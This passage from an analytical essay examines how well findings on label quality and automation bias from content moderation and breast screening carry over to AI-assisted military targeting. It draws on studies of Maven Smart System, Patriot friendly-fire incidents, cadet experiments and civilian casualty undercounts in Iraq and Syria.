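A company that employed 15,000 reviewers in 2023 can do that if it keeps people who know all 50 languages. A small platform probably cannot, and would have to use an overall figure that may hide poor results in its less common languages. Some measurements can reuse the same labels. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) uses a labelled sample to work out how often items with a given score are violations, so that Pinterest can estimate prevalence in each product experiment from the scores alone. This method fails if an experiment changes how often items with a given score are violations, for example by attracting a kind of content that the labelled sample did not include.

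Written rules also leave some cases undecided. According to Pinterest's researchers, ambiguous cases and shifts in what people post change the daily estimate more than sampling error does in many policy areas. Labelling more items does not help when the labeller is unsure what the rule means. Pinterest's experts study the widely seen items that keep appearing in the sample as violations and decide whether each is a false alarm, a new threat or a sign that the policy is unclear. If the policy is unclear, they clarify it and change the model's instructions, and the gold set must then be relabelled to match.

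## Which findings carry over to military targeting

Armed forces also collect far more material than people can examine. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone watching the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Militaries therefore want triage software for the same reason platforms and hospitals do, but there is much less evidence about how it affects human judgment in military use. Most of that evidence comes from experiments with volunteers, investigations of accidents, and reporting by journalists who visited bombed buildings.

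### How a target is chosen and checked

In the American-led air war against Islamic State (ISIS), which began in 2014, intelligence analysts nominated targets and passed them to "targeteers", specialists who planned the attack using 3-D computer models. Geographical Imaginations' *Those who don't count and those who can't count* reproduces this description from an article by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal. Officers then had to estimate how many civilians the strike might kill. Khan (2021) explains in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* that they could approve the strike only if the expected deaths were proportionate to the military advantage. They planned some strikes well in advance and others with an aircraft already overhead.

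After a strike, analysts used video to judge what the weapon had hit. If someone alleged that civilians had died, military experts reviewed the evidence and classed the allegation as "credible" if they thought it was more likely than not to be true. Most allegations came from outside the military, for example from charities, news outlets or social media.

Each step leaves a record that could serve as a label. "Approved" means that a commander accepted the evidence, and "destroyed" means that the weapon worked. A model trained on either label would not necessarily learn whether the building was an ISIS headquarters.

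### What Maven Smart System does

The best-documented AI targeting system is the American military's Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and every US combatant command now uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

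According to CSIS, the software's image-recognition models search live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each potential target, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program. Analysts also use language models to get answers to questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections. So the software helps with nomination, planning and assessment, while people validate the labels and order the strikes.

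The system lets each person do much more. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as one from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, and 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS concludes that the system speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous, but supports this with figures on speed and staffing rather than error rates.

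Unlike at Meta, automation in military targeting may not reduce the number of human labels. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software does the gathering, the same analysts can label many more objects. But most of these labels would be quick judgments on objects the software had already boxed and named, so the military could end up with more labels in total but fewer independent ones.

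Little public evidence shows whether these verdicts are used to train later models, and even less shows whether decisions to strike are. CSIS reports that people validate the software's labels, but not what happens to their corrections. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted by Harper, said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres and wants its own secure ones. This suggests that it wants to train on classified data, but the data could be satellite images that annotators label for the purpose. A model can learn to recognise missile launchers from such images without any record of who approved an attack. Past targeting decisions may therefore be used to train the software that proposes new targets, but nobody outside can confirm it.

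### Recognising an object and judging an attack

Whether a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher is a question of fact. Someone can check by visiting the site, examining the wreckage or using another sensor, and the result can serve as a reference standard, much as a biopsy does in medical imaging.

Labeling the launcher a "lawful target" is a judgment, like a moderator's ruling. International humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage that the commander anticipates. Because the second rule concerns expectations, the number of civilians a strike kills can't settle whether it was lawful, even if that number is zero. Two experienced lawyers could disagree about the same strike, with no test to show which of them was right.

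Many strikes also depend on who somebody is. Whether a man belongs to an armed group is a factual question, but analysts usually have to infer the answer from indirect evidence and may never learn if they were right. In April 2016, the American military reported that it had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian ISIS recruiter, in a strike on a house in Mosul. The Pentagon says four civilians died in the strike. Prakash's arrest at the Turkish border months later showed that he was alive, but the record might still list him as dead if he had been less well known.

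Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) point out that AI's progress in predicting from data does not necessarily mean that machines can replace human decision-makers. Even if a model recognises launchers very well, a commander still has to decide whether to attack them.

### Whether soldiers follow wrong suggestions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

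People with the least background in AI changed their answers after about 20% of AI suggestions. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge of a technology makes people overconfident about it.

Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, since about half of the suggestions were correct. Participants had also averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have given 50%, so many had good reason to take advice. The experiment is better evidence about who relies on software than about how often trained officers would accept a wrong suggestion.

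Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was correct or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

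The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the groups differed in other ways. Cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, and the public scored 52%. The researchers adjusted for these scores but could not adjust for timing. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of training in the average military.

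Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that training had not reduced distrust of good advice. This figure is hard to interpret. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

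The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the software did not flag it. The radiologists in the study by Taib and colleagues made this error with the cancers their software missed. In targeting, an officer might overlook a family in a courtyard because no yellow box appeared around them.

*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) found the opposite of automation bias in two experiments using a replica of a real targeting system. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, according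 to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026).

This is good evidence, from a large sample, that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice. But the study compared two sources of advice, so it does not show how often participants would catch a wrong suggestion. If officers approved 80% of wrong nominations from human analysts and 70% of wrong ones from software, they would distrust the software more but still approve most of its mistakes. Participants also knew that nobody would die. Shereshevsky calls for caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

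Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre found that participants in their realistic simulations of lethal-force decisions did not always take the AI's information into account. This is further evidence against assuming that people will defer to AI. As with the studies of moderators, though, none of these experiments followed professionals through months of routine use.

### Patriot missiles and the USS Vincennes

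Some evidence also comes from combat. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reviews the three friendly-fire incidents involving the US Army's Patriot air defence system during the 2003 Iraq war. In two of them, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and a total of three people died. The third began when someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

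The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures had caused the Patriot incidents. It faulted the system's displays and software and the way the Army operated it. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that training relied too much on rote drills. Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which encouraged crews to trust it. In some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target.

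The incidents show that human confirmation can fail in war even when an organisation intends it as a safeguard, but not how often it fails, because investigators looked only at cases that had already gone wrong. Air defence crews also have very little time, whereas officers planning a strike on a building may have days.

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, killed nearly 300 people because they trusted a machine too little. The ship's Aegis system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down.

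Investigators could find these errors because they later knew the identity of each aircraft. An air force knows which of its planes failed to return, and an airline knows where its flights are, but nobody has a comparable record of who was inside a house in Mosul.

### What strikes leave on the record

In July 2016, American forces bombed what they believed were three ISIS staging areas near Tokhar, a village in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. The strikes had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers. A model trained on the original report would learn to treat such houses as staging areas. In the intensive care simulation by Adam and colleagues, wrong predictions were recorded as correct in much the same way.

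Later reviews could in principle correct such labels. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, and Khan found that officials had classed 216 as credible. Officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They often dismissed an allegation because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too brief to establish whether there were any. In many cases, the command that approved a strike also reviewed it.

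The closest thing to an outside audit is Khan and Gopal's ground survey in The New York Times' *The Uncounted* (2017). Between April 2016 and June 2017, they visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq, interviewed hundreds of people and examined bomb fragments and satellite images. They also gave coalition analysts the coordinates of all 103 airstrikes they had identified in three areas that ISIS had controlled. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate in the coalition's own data. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or one in 157, according to Democracy Now! (2017).

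Khan and Gopal got similar rates when they changed the distance limit for including a strike. With a limit of 600 metres, 15 of 65 strikes had killed at least 54 civilians, according to Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of ‘precision’ bombings* (2018). If those 65 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of strikes that killed civilians would run from about 15% to 35%, and even 15% is more than 20 times the official rate. They were not a random sample of all strikes in Iraq, and the three areas may have been more dangerous for civilians than most, but that would have to explain a very large gap. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, called the survey the first large, methodical one of its kind in the war and noted that the coalition had not publicly responded three weeks later.

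If one in five was the true rate for all 14,000 strikes, about 2,800 would have killed civilians, and the official count would have included only 3% of those. A model trained on the official data to predict which strikes endanger civilians would greatly underestimate the risk, because almost all of the harmful strikes would be labeled "no civilian deaths".

The gap is smaller when measured in deaths. Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* estimates that the campaign killed between 8,264 and 13,360 civilians, six to nine times the official figure of 1,417. This estimate covers Syria as well as Iraq and relies on local reports. The coalition disputes such estimates because outsiders compile them from afar, using news and testimony. That objection applies much less to people who visited the sites.

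A strike can kill civilians even when analysts choose the right target. Khan and Gopal attribute some of the deaths to civilians being near a real ISIS target, and many others to flawed or outdated intelligence in which civilians were mistaken for fighters. Their survey is therefore a better measure of harm to civilians than of the accuracy of target labels.

It also covers only places that the coalition bombed, and militaries seldom examine people they never struck. If an analyst wrongly clears a fighter, the mistake may come to light when the fighter attacks someone, but a shopkeeper wrongly listed as a fighter may stay on the list for years if no strike follows. If the military trained a model on its files, the training data would include that false positive, and there would be no death to prompt anyone to question it.

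### How targeting compares with moderation and screening

| | Content moderation | Breast screening | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth surfaces later | Rarely | Often, through biopsies and registries | Sometimes for objects, seldom for people |
| Base rate | Very low for most violations | Under 1% | Unpublished, and varies by place and target |
| Number of cases | Billions of posts a month | Tens of thousands of exams per programme | Thousands of strikes per campaign |
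| Changes in rules | Frequent, partly public | Occasional | Vary by campaign, often secret |
| Adversaries who adapt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistakes are reversible | Usually, for removed posts | Often, if found early | Not if someone dies |
| Appeal | Available, but uneven | Patients can seek another examination | Almost none |
| Time per decision | Often under a minute | Often under a minute | Seconds to days |
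| Outside access to records | Summary reports | Trials and registries | Mainly leaks, lawsuits and site visits |

The base rate matters most when software looks for people. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 5,000 are fighters, and the software catches 90% of the fighters but wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. It would list 4,500 fighters and 9,950 civilians, so more than two thirds of the people on the list would be civilians. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of civilians, it would list 995 of them, and 82% of the people on the list would be fighters. An officer who checks names from the list needs to know which case applies, but can't learn that from the list. Along a front line where most of the armoured vehicles belong to the enemy, the same error rates would cause far fewer mistakes.

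The number of strikes, though large for a war, is small for measuring errors. A military would need about 100 checked cases for each sensor, region and kind of target, just as a platform needs about 100 known violations for each rule and language. Khan and Gopal's reporting took 18 months and covered 103 strikes in enough detail to compare with coalition data.

Rules also change between campaigns. Militaries write rules of engagement, their orders on when to use force, for a particular theatre and can introduce them quickly. Khan reports that authority to approve strikes in Afghanistan often moved further down the chain of command under the first Trump administration. An archive that combines several campaigns could therefore mix approvals based on different standards of evidence, with nothing in the labels to distinguish them.

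The software can change just as abruptly. Anthropic's model Claude has powered Maven Smart System's language functions. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon required its suppliers to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic has challenged that decision in court. A replacement model might rank the same evidence differently, much as a new model at Meta could change which posts count as violations.

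Unlike tumours, armies try to avoid detection. They camouflage vehicles and build decoys, and fighters who learn which behaviour a model detects can stop doing it. Old labels then become less useful, as they do in content moderation when users invent a coded phrase. Shereshevsky suggests that if the law protected civilians more strictly in AI-assisted strikes, defenders might place more fighters among civilians, which could also change what a model has to recognise.

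Someone whom a military mistakes for a fighter has almost no way to appeal. Basim Razzo lost his wife, daughter, brother and nephew when coalition aircraft bombed two family homes in Mosul in 2015. The following February he took a nine-page dossier to the American embassy in Baghdad. The embassy had no procedure for Iraqi victims, so he had to present it at the office that serves American citizens. Khan and Gopal found that survivors like him remained marked as possible ISIS sympathisers with no clear way to correct the record. Militaries therefore get hardly any of the labels, themselves biased, that platforms get from appeals.

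How long officers spend on each decision is disputed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, which is a poor guide to how carefully people checked. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each would have had over an hour per target, and staff had probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

The best-known claim is about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches data on suspected combatants and recommends targets. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, cites reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets early in the Gaza war and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the reports of such hurried decisions are probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting to argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders accepted.

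A 20-second review can be careful when most of the relevant evidence fits on one screen, as it does with a mammogram. Radiologists in the Swedish reader study took 21 seconds per exam without AI. But identifying a fighter may mean weighing informants, messages and months of movements, and an officer with only 20 seconds could check little more than whether the software's summary looked plausible.

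Approval logs would help settle the dispute, but outsiders seldom see such records. Khan obtained the Pentagon's casualty assessments only through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. Before that, fewer than 20 of the assessments made since late 2014 were public. The military itself learned little from them. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who analysed the assessments for an official study in 2018, told The New York Times that almost all of his findings had disappeared from the final report.

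### Exercises, simulations and human approval

Unlike platforms, militaries can create cases with known answers. In an exercise, they can place 50 real vehicles and 50 decoys in a training area and record where each one is. Observers can then count what the software missed and what it wrongly flagged, and repeat the test after every update. They could also plant wrong suggestions to see whether officers catch them, without endangering anyone. For recognising objects, these tests could produce better labels than most platforms have.

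Exercises work less well for judgments about people. Their designers have to decide how civilians behave, and many of the errors Khan describes came from wrong assumptions about civilian behaviour. Officers saw no civilians because families were asleep indoors during the Ramadan fast. They mistook men on motorcycles for an attack formation, and rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters. A simulation built on the same assumptions would reward a model for making the same mistakes. If half the objects in an exercise were real targets, officers might also become too ready to say yes, as radiologists did when half the women on their list had cancer.

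The other safeguard is human approval, which means that a person labels every strike. The cadet and Israeli experiments give some reason to expect that trained people will question software, but the Patriot incidents show that an institution can undo this by training people to react quickly and trust the system.

The strongest argument for using AI in targeting is that people have done it badly without AI. Most of the strikes that Khan and Gopal investigated took place before Project Maven existed. Analysts sometimes missed civilians who were visible in the surveillance footage. In Ramadi in 2015, observers saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position, and the object turned out to be a child. Software that reliably detected people in video could have prevented some of these deaths. Shereshevsky accepts that military AI may improve the ability to distinguish lawful from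 unlawful targets.

Total harm also depends on how many strikes a military carries out. If software halved the share of strikes that kill civilians but the number of strikes rose tenfold, five times as many strikes would kill civilians. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany argue that armies have often not attacked every lawful target, partly because they could not find them all. In their illustration, human analysts identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system identifies 50 in a day. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical and leaves open whether armies without such systems would cause less destruction. Lewis made a similar point about precise missiles. He said the military had used them to attack in places where it could not have attacked before, rather than to reduce the risk to civilians.

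### How far each finding carries over

| Finding from moderation or medicine | Carries over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling only flagged cases hides what the classifier missed | Strongly | The arithmetic is the same, and people whom nobody strikes seldom get a second look |
| Changes in rules, reviewers or software change the labels | Strongly | Rules and approval authority vary between campaigns |
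| Wrong predictions can enter the record as correct | Strongly | Strikes in Iraq and Syria produced such records |
| Retraining on those records makes later models worse | Partly | Likely if it happens, but public evidence that it does is thin |
| People follow wrong suggestions | Partly | Patriot crews did, but cadets did so less than the public |
| The mix of cases changes reviewers' standards | Partly | The cause is general, but nobody has published a test with targeting staff |
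| Unaided skill declines | Partly | The medical evidence is mixed, and military evidence is lacking |
| Random audits reveal missed cases | Partly | They work for objects, but for people the true answer is often unavailable |
| AI triage can keep or improve accuracy with fewer readers | Partly for objects, not at all for lawfulness | Only objects have a reference standard |
| Later diagnoses correct old labels | Not at all | No registry records who was a fighter |
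| Successful appeals supply labels | Not at all | Almost nobody can appeal |

The three strong grades depend on how militaries select and record cases, not on careless officers or poor software. Even a very accurate model would leave the cases it missed without labels, and even a careful officer's approval would record only what he believed at the time.

Automation bias gets a partial grade because the direct evidence is mixed and depends heavily on the setting. A Patriot crew with seconds to act and orders to trust the system is a poor model for a lawyer reviewing a planned strike. The lawyer may be more like the Israeli participants, although those participants did not have to review hundreds of nominations a week.

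Deskilling could matter more in war than in a clinic, even if it is mild. A radiologist whose software fails can still read mammograms, though perhaps slightly less well. If a 20-person cell does work that once took 2,000 people, it can't do that work by hand when an enemy jams its data links, however skilled its members are.

MASAI and similar trials are the best evidence that software can safely replace some human readings, and their method is most of what carries over to military targeting. A military could randomly assign targeting teams in an exercise to work with or without AI, then compare how many hidden vehicles they find and how many decoys they attack. This would test recognition well. The exercise could also show whether AI changes how often officers approve a strike in a staged dilemma. It could not show which approvals were right unless the designers had settled the legal answer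 beforehand, and in that case it would measure how well officers agree with the designers.
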